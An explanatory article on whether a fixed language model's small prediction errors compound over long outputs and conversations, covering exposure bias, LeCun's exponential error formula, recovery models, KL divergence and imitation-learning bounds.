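# Compounding mismatch in language models over long interactions

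## How a fixed model takes part in a changing conversation

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. A company trains the model on a huge body of text and then releases it. After that, the model normally learns nothing more from the people who talk to it, though their conversations can go in any direction.

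Compounding mismatch is the idea that a fixed model's small errors can build on each other over a long interaction. The model's predictions don't quite fit the user's situation, the resulting replies become part of the conversation, and the model then bases its next predictions on a conversation that those replies have pushed off course. In the pessimistic version of the idea, the error grows with every exchange, while in a milder version, users and models correct most of the error as they go, and it levels off.

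### What the model reads at each turn

Language models handle text in tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *Conversational Alignment with Artificial Intelligence in Context* (Sterken and Kirkpatrick, 2025) gives the examples of "cat", which may be a single token, and "unhappy", which a model may split into "un-" and "happy". The model assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) describes how a loop generates text from these probabilities. The loop starts with a special opening symbol, draws a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats with the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation, because each new prediction depends on the earlier ones. The basic loop has no step for removing a token, so the model can only make up for a poor choice in the text that follows.

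The context is the text the model can read when it produces the next token, and a turn is one user message and the model's reply. Sterken and Kirkpatrick illustrate a conversation with two short turns about Paris, and adding a third shows how a mismatch can arise. At the start, the context contains any developer instructions and the question "What is the capital of France?". The model produces "Paris".

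The user then asks "Is it big?". The model reads the first question, its own answer and the new question as one string, which is why "it" can refer to Paris. It replies that the city has 2.1 million people. But suppose the user meant area, because they were wondering whether to cross the city on foot. When they write "Too far to walk, then?" in the third turn, the context contains an answer about population that missed the point. The model may reply about distance, which clears up the misunderstanding, or it may continue from its earlier answer and write about crowded streets. The argument that mismatch compounds depends on how often the model continues from its earlier answer this way, and on how much of the misunderstanding survives into turn four.

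Every model has a context window, which is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. When a conversation outgrows the window, the oldest tokens drop out, and developers try to reduce the loss with summaries or with stored notes that the system can retrieve. In a long conversation, the model can therefore lose access to an early correction as easily as to an early mistake.

The model's weights, the learned numbers that turn a context into probabilities, stay the same throughout the exchange about Paris. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Companies update their models separately, by training a new version and releasing it in place of the old one. When a chatbot recalls a user's name or consults an uploaded file, the system has added text to the context without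 changing the weights.

A model's behaviour can change during a conversation even though its weights are fixed, because its output probabilities depend on the context. Adaptation through the context alone is called in-context learning. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth found that sixteen models converged strongly to the style of the dialogues they continued.

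### How training fits the weights

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model predicts the successive tokens of existing text. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is a product of next-token probabilities:

p(w₁, …, w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

To make a model give human writing the highest possible probability, a developer trains it to predict each token from the tokens that a person wrote before it. This is called teacher forcing, a term that *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) traces to Williams and Zipser in 1989. If a training text contains the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" and the model puts most of its probability on "Lyon" for the last word, training adjusts the weights to make "Paris" more likely. The next prediction still follows "Paris", so the model never has to continue a text that says "Lyon".

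In use, each token the model generates becomes part of the context for the next one. Exposure bias is the gap that can arise because a model trains on human-written context but must continue its own text in use. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) explains that training never exposes the model to its own mistakes, so the text it has to continue in use does not resemble the text it learned from. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) uses P_D for the distribution of the human data and P_M for the distribution of the trained model.

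Schmidt is sceptical of how much people infer from this. He treats teacher forcing as the cause, "if any", and exposure bias as the symptom, and points out that using human-written context follows from the product above once a developer decides to maximise likelihood. In principle, a model with enough capacity could match the training distribution under this procedure, and its own text would then look like the text it trained on. Schmidt attributes the problems seen in practice to a failure to generalise, judged by some standard other than likelihood that critics seldom specify. Teacher forcing therefore makes exposure bias possible but doesn't guarantee any damage, and researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) accepts evidence that it may be small in text but reports a considerable effect for tokens that encode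 sound.

Pretraining also doesn't account for the effects of what the model writes. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness. The training text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next. A comment under the post gives a toy case in which each training example has a prompt, a first answer and a second answer. The second answer is trivial to predict when the first is 0, because it is always 0 too, but when the first is 1, it depends on the prompt in a complicated way. If the model's own first answer were used for the second prediction, the model could make its task easier by answering 0 as often as possible. Training doesn't reward this, because the second prediction always follows the first answer in the data, whatever the model predicted.

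This differs from short-sightedness because, according to the post, a model gains from looking ahead. Predicting a good chess move, for example, involves working out the opponent's reply. But pretraining rewards a model for anticipating where a text is going, never for steering it somewhere better. In the Paris conversation, pretraining would not penalize an answer about population for sending the user off in the wrong direction.

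The argument is conceptual and has no measurements behind it. GPT-4 wrote most of the post, and the post's author vouches for its accuracy. The post also acknowledges limits to the argument. Training data increasingly includes text that language models wrote or influenced. After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and human or automated raters score them, so the model continues its own text and its output affects its score. But when the score covers only a single reply, it leaves out that reply's effect on the user's next message.

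### Putting a number on mismatch

A probability distribution assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and the probabilities add up to one. In a simplified example, the question "Is it big?" has two possible outcomes, an answer about population or an answer about area. People who ask this question at this point in a conversation want each equally often, so the fitting distribution is 0.5 for each. The model gives 0.9 to population and 0.1 to area.

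Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is. The fitting distribution has an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The model's has about 0.47 bits, so the model is a good deal more confident than the situation warrants. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. For each outcome, multiply the fitting probability by the base-2 logarithm of the fitting probability divided by the model's, and add up the results:

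0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.42 + 1.16 = 0.74 bits

If the model's probabilities fitted perfectly, the sum would be zero. With natural logarithms, the same gap is 0.51 nats. Swapping the two distributions, so that the model's comes first and the fitting one second, gives 0.53 bits. Figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same order.

Nobody knows which distribution over replies would fit a real conversation, so *Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) uses a stand-in. At each turn, it compares the tested model's token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model that reads the same history together with the user's original goal. The paper calls GPT-4.1 an anchor for comparison, not the truth. A divergence from it may be a fault in the tested model or a different and equally good way of answering.

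### The argument, premise by premise

With these concepts in place, the pessimistic argument needs five premises:

1. The model's weights stay fixed during the conversation.
2. Training fitted those weights to text that the model did not cause.
3. The user's wording, facts and aims move.
4. Each reply enters the context and shapes the user's next message.
5. Correction removes less mismatch than each turn adds.

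If all five hold for as long as the conversation lasts, the mismatch keeps growing.

The premises come from separate literatures, and no standard text seems to join them. Research on exposure bias supplies the premise about training but contains little about users. Dongre and colleagues report, and then dispute, a "prevailing intuition" that drift accumulates without limit. Li (2026) comes closest to a full statement in *When Both Sides Adapt*, a paper about how companies should compare models when each model's replies influence what users ask next. Li describes the whole loop between user and model but does not base it on how the model learned.

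Some of the premises follow from how developers build these systems. Fixed weights are a design choice that could change. Oxford AIGI discusses continual learning, in which the weights would update during use, and judges that large-scale versions have not yet arrived for the most advanced models. The systems are also designed to add each reply to the context, at least until the context window fills. The premise about training is true by construction for pretraining on human text, but only partly true for later training.

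The remaining claims are empirical. There is good evidence that users' input shifts in a broad sense. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained 81 models on 4.68 million prompts and tested them in 192 settings where the prompts came from a later period, another group of users or another region. Even moderate shifts were associated with an average performance drop of 73%. But these are differences between populations of prompts, and they do not show how much one person's input shifts within a conversation. Sterken and Kirkpatrick give the example of a user who moves from climate policy to historical precedents and risks derailing the exchange unless they set the scene again. This is plausible, but they do not measure it. To support the claim that replies shape the next message, Li cites laboratory studies in which people changed their prompts after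 seeing a model's output. But a message shaped by the model's reply can also be a repair, such as "No, I meant on foot."

The argument depends mostly on the premise about correction, and the model's design doesn't determine whether that premise is true. *Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that a model can benefit from correction even when its weights are fixed. Its experiments gave frozen-weights agents (models that carry out tasks over several steps) a verdict on the outcome or a correction after the fact, and stored what the agents learned from it for later use. That was enough for the agents to keep improving. The conditions were favorable, since the customers were simulated and the feedback was perfectly reliable, whereas feedback from real use arrives late, goes missing or turns out to be wrong. Whether correction is effective in ordinary conversation depends on how much of it there is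 and how good it is.

Compounding mismatch is easy to confuse with the feedback loop described in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), in which people absorb ideas from a model, write under its influence, and so supply the text that trains the next version. The paper's analysis of real chat logs found lasting losses of conceptual diversity in users' messages after the release of new GPT versions, alongside some increases. That loop depends on the weights changing from one release to the next, whereas the argument about compounding mismatch has to work within a single set of weights.

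### The gain of the loop

A small formula helps to show what the premises do and do not imply. Let d(t) be the deviation after t turns, m the new mismatch that each turn adds, and g the gain, the share of one turn's deviation that carries into the next:

d(t+1) = g · d(t) + m

This is an illustration, and a real conversation is unlikely to follow it exactly. With m = 1 and no initial deviation, it gives the following values.

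| Gain g | After 5 turns | After 10 turns | After 30 turns | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | levels off at 2 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 6.5 | 9.6 | levels off at 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | grows by 1 a turn |
| 1.1 | 6.1 | 15.9 | about 164 | runs away |

If the gain g is below one, the deviation approaches m/(1 − g). If g is exactly one, old deviations never fade and new ones add to them. If g is above one, each deviation leads to a larger one.

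Li derives the same form by treating the user's and the model's responses separately. In what Li calls a highly stylised model, a single number represents each prompt and each reply. A change of one unit in a reply shifts the user's next prompt by γ_P, and a change of one unit in a prompt shifts the model's reply by γ_M. Each trip around the loop therefore multiplies a disturbance by γ_P · γ_M, which corresponds to g. If a user reacts strongly (0.9) to a model that hardly responds to changes in wording (0.2), the gain is only 0.18. A disturbance persists only if both sides are responsive. Li's model assumes that each reply depends only on the latest prompt, but a real chatbot also reads its own earlier replies, so a deviation can also affect the next turn without passing through the user.

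Dongre and colleagues fit the measured change in divergence from one turn to the next as a + b·D, where D is the current divergence. This is equivalent to the recursion with m = a and g = 1 + b, so a negative b means a gain below one.

The formula also shows a gap in the pessimistic argument. The deviation changes by m − (1 − g) · d(t) over one turn. When the gain is below one, the amount that correction removes, (1 − g) · d(t), grows with the deviation. Early on this amount is smaller than m, as the premise about correction says, so the deviation climbs. The climb stops at the ceiling, where the two amounts are equal. Someone who watched only the first few turns could therefore correctly observe that each turn adds more than correction removes, even though the deviation stays bounded. Unbounded growth requires the premise to hold at every level of deviation. It is far from obvious that it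 would, because a user may overlook a slightly odd answer but object at once to an absurd one.

Real quantities also have limits. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, and Li notes that bounded measures do not grow without limit even in the explosive case. Mismatch that levels off can still be a problem, because a ceiling of 10 may be well above what a user can tolerate.

In the table, the deviation after five turns is 4.1 for a gain of 0.9, 5 for a gain of 1 and 6.1 for a gain of 1.1. Ordinary experimental noise would make these cases hard to tell apart in a five-turn test. But by turn 30, the deviations are 9.6, 30 and 164.

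## The formula for compounding error and its assumptions

The best-known argument that errors compound considers only the tokens of a single answer and leaves out the user. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made it in 2023. He wrote that errors accumulate and that training can shrink the problem but never eliminate it, in posts preserved on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*.

### LeCun's argument

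LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides of a Harvard lecture, pictures all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. Each new token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens is correct only if none of its tokens does so:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer is 99% after one token, 98% after two, and about 50% after 69. The length at which the chance falls to 50% is the half-life, which is roughly 0.693 divided by e. If e is 0.1%, the half-life is 693 tokens.

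| Length of answer | e = 1% | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 36.6% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.004% | 36.8% | 90.5% |
| 10,000 tokens | practically 0 | 0.005% | 36.8% |

Solving the formula for n gives the length a model can reach at a chosen level of reliability. For a probability p of a correct answer, n is about −ln(p)/e, so dividing e by ten multiplies the length by ten. Raising accuracy per token from 99% to 99.9% is a small gain on a test of single steps, but it raises the half-life from 69 tokens to 693. Higher reliability requires shorter outputs. At 99.9% accuracy per token, a model that has to be right nine times out of ten can write only about 105 tokens.

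So the formula fits the views of both optimists, who expect e to keep falling, and pessimists, who point out that any fixed e ends in failure. LeCun took the pessimistic view in his Harvard slides, where he called autoregressive models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", but gave no measured value for e.

LeCun has since qualified the argument. In a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His slide in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (2025) adds the words "assuming independence of errors" but keeps the conclusion. The formula no longer appears in the text of *World Models* (2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. His main objection there is that agents built on language models act without predicting the consequences.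 Brown University (2026) quotes him calling this "a very bad way to produce an action".

By June 2026 he was executive chairman of AMI Labs, a startup building an alternative. Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026) reports that he conceded better language models could be one path forward, but "kind of a slow way", which is a much milder judgment than "doomed". He still objects to autoregression. In an interview covered by 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, he maintained that developers cannot eliminate false statements from these models, because nothing in the architecture checks the output against the facts.

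LeCun's alternative also uses its own predictions as input. The Brown slides describe planning with a world model, a system that predicts the results of actions, "applied auto-regressively in representation space". Errors could build up there too, and his remedy is to make long-range predictions at a more abstract level, with fewer details to get wrong.

### A constant error rate

The formula uses the same e for every token. Without that assumption, let e_t be the probability that token t leaves the set of correct answers, given that all earlier tokens stayed inside it. Then

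P(correct) = (1 − e₁) · (1 − e₂) · … · (1 − e_n)

Whether this product goes to zero depends on the sum of the error rates. Suppose the rate at token t is 1/(t+1)², which is 25% for the first token and about 0.01% for the hundredth. The sum stays finite, and the probability of a correct answer never drops below 50%, however long the answer gets. Now suppose the rate is 1/(t+1), which is 50% for the first token and about 1% for the hundredth. The sum grows without limit, and the probability that an n-token answer is correct is 1/(n+1), which goes to zero. A falling error rate therefore keeps the probability from going to zero only if it falls fast enough for the sum to stay finite.

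Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that most tokens hardly matter. A few key tokens, such as factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, determine whether a long answer holds together. Grammar and the preceding text largely settle the others, and the paper takes their error rate to approach zero as context accumulates. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

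P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and of all other tokens. Everything now turns on how k grows. Arbuzov and colleagues expect it to grow more slowly than the answer, and perhaps to stop growing once the text has committed itself on the main points. To see how much this matters, take an answer of 1,000 tokens that contains 90 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, and let the other tokens always be right. The answer is correct 40% of the time. Longer answers then fare as follows.

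| Growth of key tokens | Key tokens in 10,000 | Correct at 10,000 | Correct at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 900 | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| With the square root of length | 285 | 5.7% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 120 | 30% | 22% |
| None after the first 90 | 90 | 40% | 40% |

The paper's evidence doesn't establish the more hopeful rows. Its central figure, taken from earlier work, is that about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. But if the share stays at 9%, the number of key tokens grows in proportion to length, and the decay is still exponential, only slower. The paper also cites a method that compressed the context by 99% while losing less than 1.5% in accuracy, as evidence that k must have a ceiling. But the remaining 1% still grows with the length of the text.

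Arbuzov and colleagues call their framework "a synthesis, not a derivation" and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark. Their regimes are hypotheses about the shape of the curve, and no fitted data yet distinguish between them.

### Independent errors

The product above does not assume that errors are independent, because each e_t is already conditional on the earlier tokens. Dependence becomes a problem when someone estimates one average error rate from many answers and puts it into the formula.

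If half of a model's questions are easy and it never errs on them, while e is 0.2% on the hard half, the average e is 0.1%. With that average, the formula gives a 37% chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct. The actual figure is 57%, because all of the easy answers and 13.5% of the hard ones are correct. At 10,000 tokens the formula gives practically zero, but half of the answers are still correct. Whenever error rates differ between answers, using the average in the formula underestimates how many long answers are correct.

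LeCun himself described a similar split in the 2024 interview. He said that people's questions resemble each other, so a developer can fine-tune a model on perhaps 80% of them, but that an enormous number of other prompts remain. If he is right, e is low for familiar questions and higher for unusual ones, so no single value represents both.

Errors may also make further errors more likely, as experiments on models reading their own mistakes have found. This does not change the probability of an error-free answer, since the first error already rules that out. It does affect how far the answer strays afterwards and whether it recovers.

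Arbuzov and colleagues also cite evidence from self-consistency, a technique in which a model solves a problem several times and the most common final answer is used. It raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They argue that uniformly compounding errors would only have produced more failures. This goes too far, because if each attempt has a 40% chance of success and the failures scatter over many wrong answers, the right answer will usually be the most common one, even if every attempt follows LeCun's formula. The result is good evidence that errors differ between attempts, but weak evidence about how they build up within one.

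### Getting back on track

In LeCun's tree, an answer that leaves the set of correct answers never returns. The boundary of that set depends on whether an answer that corrects itself counts as correct. Suppose a model writes that the capital of France is "Lyon, no, Paris". If a reader accepts this, the word "Lyon" never took the answer outside the set, because a correct continuation still existed. The e in the formula is then the rate of errors that no later text can repair, which may be far lower than the rate of visible errors.

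Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes the assumption explicit and compares it with a simple alternative. In the alternative, the text is either on track or off track at each step, and it can recover after it slips.

Suppose a text has a 0.001 probability of slipping at each step and, once it has slipped, a 0.05 probability of recovering at each step. On average, it stays on track for 1,000 steps and then takes 20 to recover. In the long run it is therefore on track for 1,000 of every 1,020 steps, or about 98% of the time. With the same error rate, LeCun's formula gives a 37% probability that the text is still on track at step 1,000.

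| Step | Has never erred | Is on track now |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 98.0% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 98.0% |

Both columns correctly describe the same process, but they measure different things. The process is also a case of the loop d(t+1) = g · d(t) + m, where d is the probability of being off track, g is the gain, and m is the new mismatch. Here g is 0.949 and m is 0.001, so the ceiling on d is about 2%. If recovery is impossible, g rises to 0.999 and the ceiling rises to 100%.

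The recovery rate of 0.05 is an invented number, and the reassuring result depends on it. The long-run share of time on track is r/(e + r), where e is the probability of slipping and r is the probability of recovering. That share falls to 50% if recovery is as rare as error, and to 9% if the recovery rate is 0.0001.

Which column matters depends on the task. Someone drafting an essay or debugging a program can throw away bad versions, so only the final version counts. An agent that sends payments or deletes files needs to avoid even one irreversible error. In the interview that 鉅亨網 covered, LeCun draws a similar contrast between chatbots and robots, saying that a user can ask a chatbot to try again but that often nobody can undo a robot's wrong movement.

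Conversation falls somewhere in between, because the user reads each reply as it arrives. In the Paris example, a wrong impression about walking distance does no harm if the next reply corrects it, unless the user has already set off on foot.

A popular reply to LeCun is that models visibly correct themselves. Arbuzov and colleagues cite the writer Gwern, who pointed to models that reach a wrong intermediate result while working through a problem in writing, then revise it. In these cases the probability of error rises and then falls within one answer, which refutes any claim that it can only rise.

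The reply establishes that the recovery rate is above zero, but a few striking examples can't settle whether recovery keeps pace with error. Some errors are also hard to notice. Arbuzov and colleagues describe mistakes on key tokens after which the text stays fluent and consistent with the mistake, so little prompts the model to go back. And a model that rechecks its work may replace a correct result with a wrong one, which raises the rate of slipping.

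LeCun seems to have accepted part of the reply from early on. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023), an attendee's notes, reports him saying that a planner or a chain of thought on top of a language model can solve the problem. His more recent view is harsher. 鉅亨網 reports that he regards a chain of thought as a way to find text that sounds like a better plan, without simulating what would happen if someone carried it out.

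### Room for small errors

Most answers are still acceptable with a few imperfections. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical paper from July, allows for this by counting an output as acceptable if its distance from a reference output stays within a tolerance. For code, the distance could be the number of failed tests. For prose, it could be the difference in meaning, so a paraphrase would add no distance.

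Majumdar then assumes that at every step, even after a good start, the next token has a probability of at least ε of exceeding the whole tolerance on its own. The probability that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most exp(−εL), which is almost the same as LeCun's formula when ε is small. The proof requires only that this minimum error rate persists, not that errors are independent.

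Majumdar's theorem assumes that errors are permanent, meaning that adding tokens never brings an output closer to the reference, and that errors add up. Recovery is possible only through an ideal external checker that finds a deviation and resets the text. Because these assumptions exclude self-correction, the theorem can't count as evidence against it.

Assuming a minimum error rate is also a strong condition. Suppose an editor accepts up to three factual slips in a report, and each token can add at most one. No single token can exceed that tolerance on its own, so ε is zero and the bound exp(−εL) equals one, which is uninformative.

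Whether such a report is acceptable depends on whether the number of slips the editor tolerates grows with its length. Assume slips are independent and permanent, and occur at a rate of 0.1% per token. If the editor accepts at most three slips, 98% of reports are acceptable at 1,000 tokens, 27% at 5,000 and 1% at 10,000. If the editor accepts one slip for every 500 tokens, the figures are 92%, 98.6% and 99.8%. Longer reports do better under the second rule because the average rate of slips is half what the editor allows, and the rate in a longer report tends to be closer to that average.

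Majumdar also argues that code should withstand errors better than poetry, since a token in code depends mostly on its neighbours, while a poem's rhyme and tone tie distant words together. This is plausible, but the paper's bounds don't prove it. They give an upper bound on the extra damage from earlier errors for code-like outputs and a lower bound for poem-like outputs. Both are exponential in length, with constants the paper doesn't determine, so the two kinds of output could degrade equally fast without violating either bound.

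Majumdar examined dependencies between positions in 32-token sequences from five public datasets. He found mostly local links in code and maths, and links spread across the whole sequence in news and stories. He did not measure how often outputs remain acceptable as they get longer.

### Testing the formula against success rates

Miranda proposes a test that would pair a language model with a strict checker, such as the type-checker of Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, and record how often the system succeeds at different output lengths. The results would be compared with three curves: a constant success rate, LeCun's formula, and the chain with recovery. If the chain with recovery fit best, LeCun's algebra would still be correct but would describe the wrong system. The comparison of interest would then be between models with and without a checker, rather than between autoregressive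 models and their rivals. The post describes the test but reports no results.

A flat stretch in the curve is not enough to show that runs recover from errors, because it could also come from a set of easy problems. The earlier mixture of easy and hard questions levelled off at 50% even though no answer recovered from an error. To tell the two explanations apart, an experimenter would have to follow individual runs, note when the checker first finds an error, and count how many of the runs with an error still finish correctly.

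The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same exponential curve to AI agents in 2025, with task length in place of tokens. The length of a task here is the time a skilled person would need for it. Ord's suggestion was that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of that time, known in statistics as a constant hazard. Its success rate then has a half-life h:

P(success on a task of length t) = 2^(−t/h)

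An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. For an 80% success rate, tasks can take no more than about 19 minutes. The limit is 9 minutes for 90% and 52 seconds for 99%.

The half-life model avoids one weakness of LeCun's version because it doesn't treat every mistake as causing the task to fail. Only mistakes that remain uncorrected at the end of the task count towards the hazard, so the model is compatible with a great deal of self-correction. It does assume that the hazard doesn't change systematically with the length of the task.

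The model predicts that, whatever the half-life, the task length at 80% success is 32% of the length at 50%. A lower ratio would mean that the success rate drops quickly at first and then flattens, so the hazard falls as tasks get longer. A higher ratio would point to a rising hazard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes its results as task lengths of this kind, so the ratio is easy to check.

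Interpreting the ratio is harder. If an agent finds some tasks easy and others of the same length hard, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, and the pooled hazard falls even if the risk within each task is constant. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in other ways, such as offering more chances to test intermediate results. The half-life therefore describes an agent on a particular set of tasks and may not hold for another set.

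## How small probability differences add up along a sequence

The formulas for compounding error count mistakes, so someone has to decide which tokens are wrong. In most writing, tokens don't divide clearly into right and wrong. A model may just choose some words a little more often than people do. KL divergence can measure that difference for a single token or a whole text.

### The chain rule

Let P be the distribution of human text and M the model's distribution. Both give a text its probability by multiplying next-token probabilities. The ratio of the two is therefore a product of per-token ratios, and its logarithm is a sum:

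log [P(w₁, …, w_T) / M(w₁, …, w_T)] = Σ log [P(w_t | w_<t) / M(w_t | w_<t)]

Here w_<t stands for all the tokens before token t. Averaging both sides over human texts gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

KL(P‖M) = Σ E[ KL( P(· | w_<t) ‖ M(· | w_<t) ) ]

E means the average over openings that people wrote. The divergence between the two distributions over whole texts is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. This rule is exact and doesn't assume that tokens are independent. It also describes what pretraining does. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) points out that fitting a model to predict each next token amounts to minimising this sum.

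If every token contributes 0.01 nats, 1,000 tokens contribute 10 nats. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, a typical human text of that length is about 22,000 times as probable under P as under M. This likelihood ratio varies a lot from text to text. If the per-token differences are small and vary independently, ratios from about 250 to 2 million are common.

Suppose people choose between "but" and "however" and use each half the time, while the model uses "but" 57% of the time. The divergence is just under 0.01 nats per choice. After 1,000 such choices, the human text contains about 500 "but"s and the model's text about 570. Chance typically moves the human count by only 16 or so, so a statistician could tell the two texts apart quite reliably. In this example, the total divergence grows only because a longer text provides more evidence, since the model's thousandth choice is as good as its first.

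A total of 10 nats is also compatible with other patterns. The model could contribute 0.02 nats at each of the first 500 tokens and nothing afterwards, because by then it has learned the writer's habits from the context. Or it could fit perfectly for 900 tokens and contribute 0.1 nats at each of the last 100. The model gets worse only in the last case, and identifying that case requires the terms at each position, not just their total.

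The total divergence also doesn't show what kind of mismatch produced it. A model that copies the human probabilities 99% of the time and otherwise produces a nonsense token that no person would write has a divergence of −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. Over 1,000 tokens, a total of 10 nats can therefore come from a model that slightly overuses "but" or from one that produces about ten nonsense tokens.

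The sum has a more basic limit as a measure of compounding, because its openings come from human text and the model never has to continue its own. KL(M‖P), which swaps the distributions, obeys the same chain rule but averages over openings that the model wrote. If earlier errors make later predictions worse, the terms of this second sum can grow along the text. The chain rule holds whatever the size of the terms, so it can't be used to tell whether they grow.

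### Why a long sample can look improbable

Some defenders of LeCun's pessimism have used information theory to argue that long samples from a model must leave the human distribution. Write H(P) and H(M) for the average entropy per token of human and model text. A typical human text of n tokens has a probability of about e^(−n·H(P)). A text sampled from the model has, under the human distribution, a typical probability of about e^(−n·[H(M) + D]), where D is KL(M‖P) per token. Dividing the second by the first gives

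e^(−nτ), with τ = D + H(M) − H(P)

If τ is positive, the model's texts become exponentially less probable than human ones as they get longer. The argument is that τ must be positive because a perfect predictor with unlimited context has the lowest possible entropy, so a real model's entropy must be higher. A long enough sample would then take the model far from its training data, where it has to generalise.

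Pretraining minimises KL(P‖M), but the argument uses KL(M‖P), which is the right divergence for judging the model's own output. A low KL(P‖M) does not put an upper bound on KL(M‖P). For the model with the nonsense tokens, KL(P‖M) is 0.01 nats per token, but KL(M‖P) is infinite because people never write those tokens. A training loss therefore does not determine τ.

The entropy step is wrong as a general claim. Withholding context raises uncertainty for a predictor that makes perfect use of whatever it sees, but a trained model may be overconfident, like the one in the Paris example, and so have too little entropy. In the "but" example, every sequence of choices has the same probability under the human distribution, so τ is zero despite the mismatch.

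τ can even be negative. Suppose people choose a common word 90% of the time and a rarer one 10% of the time, while the model always chooses the common one. Then D is 0.105 nats, H(M) is zero and H(P) is 0.325, which makes τ about −0.22. The model's text is far more probable than typical human text, and the gap grows with length, although no person would avoid the rarer word a thousand times in a row. The sign of τ for a real chatbot depends on its training and on how it samples tokens, so someone has to measure it.

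A text sampled from the model is typically e^(nD) times as probable under M as under P, so a good enough detector could recognise that the model wrote it.

Even a positive τ wouldn't show that the text is bad. The probability of a long sequence shrinks exponentially because it is a product of many factors, and small differences between two writers' word probabilities multiply in the same way. A retired sailor writes "starboard" more often than the general population does. Her whole memoir is extremely improbable under the population's distribution, but every sentence in it may still make sense. A user wants the next step to be sensible given what came before, which depends on the conditional probabilities.

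This reply still assumes that the model assigns good conditional probabilities after text that nobody has written before. How well it does so may depend on the kind of writing. Ordinary web text is full of small grammatical errors followed by normal sentences, which gives a model many examples of how to continue after an error. Published scientific papers rarely show a mistake and its correction. Models may well recover better from bad grammar than from a bad step in a proof, but the probability argument doesn't establish this.

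### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on imitation learning, in which a machine learns to copy an expert from demonstrations, explains more directly how errors feed back. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the example of a self-driving car that slowly drifts off the road. A careful driver seldom ends up at the edge of the road, so the recordings contain few examples of steering back. Pretraining is also behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

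Suppose the learner makes errors on a fraction ε of steps in situations that the expert visits, over a run of T steps. If errors don't affect later steps, the expected number of errors is εT, which is 0.1 when ε = 0.001 and T = 100. But if the first error leads to situations absent from the training data and every later step is also wrong, the expected number can reach εT², which is 10.

A simple case reaches this maximum. Suppose the learner has a 10% chance of error on the first step and, as long as it stays on the expert's path, none on the other 99. Its average error rate is 0.1% per step. One run in ten goes wrong on the first step and has a cost of 100 units, so the average cost is 10. Spreading the error evenly over the steps lowers the average cost to about 4.9, because most first errors then come later, with fewer steps left to go wrong.

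Quadratic growth is a milder claim than exponential growth. It means that the error at each step rises linearly, which corresponds to a gain of exactly one in the loop formula. The growth must also end, because the total number of errors cannot exceed the number of steps. With ε = 0.001, the bound εT² reaches T at 1,000 steps and is uninformative beyond that.

Ross and Bagnell established this result in 2010. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives it as a bound on the learner's shortfall in total payoff, which is at most about R·T·ε, where R is the range of the total payoff for a run. If every step can earn up to one unit, R equals T and the bound is quadratic in T. Ross and Bagnell also used a task with only three possible situations to prove that nobody can improve the bound in general. The bound describes the worst case, and ε counts errors only in situations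 the expert would have reached.

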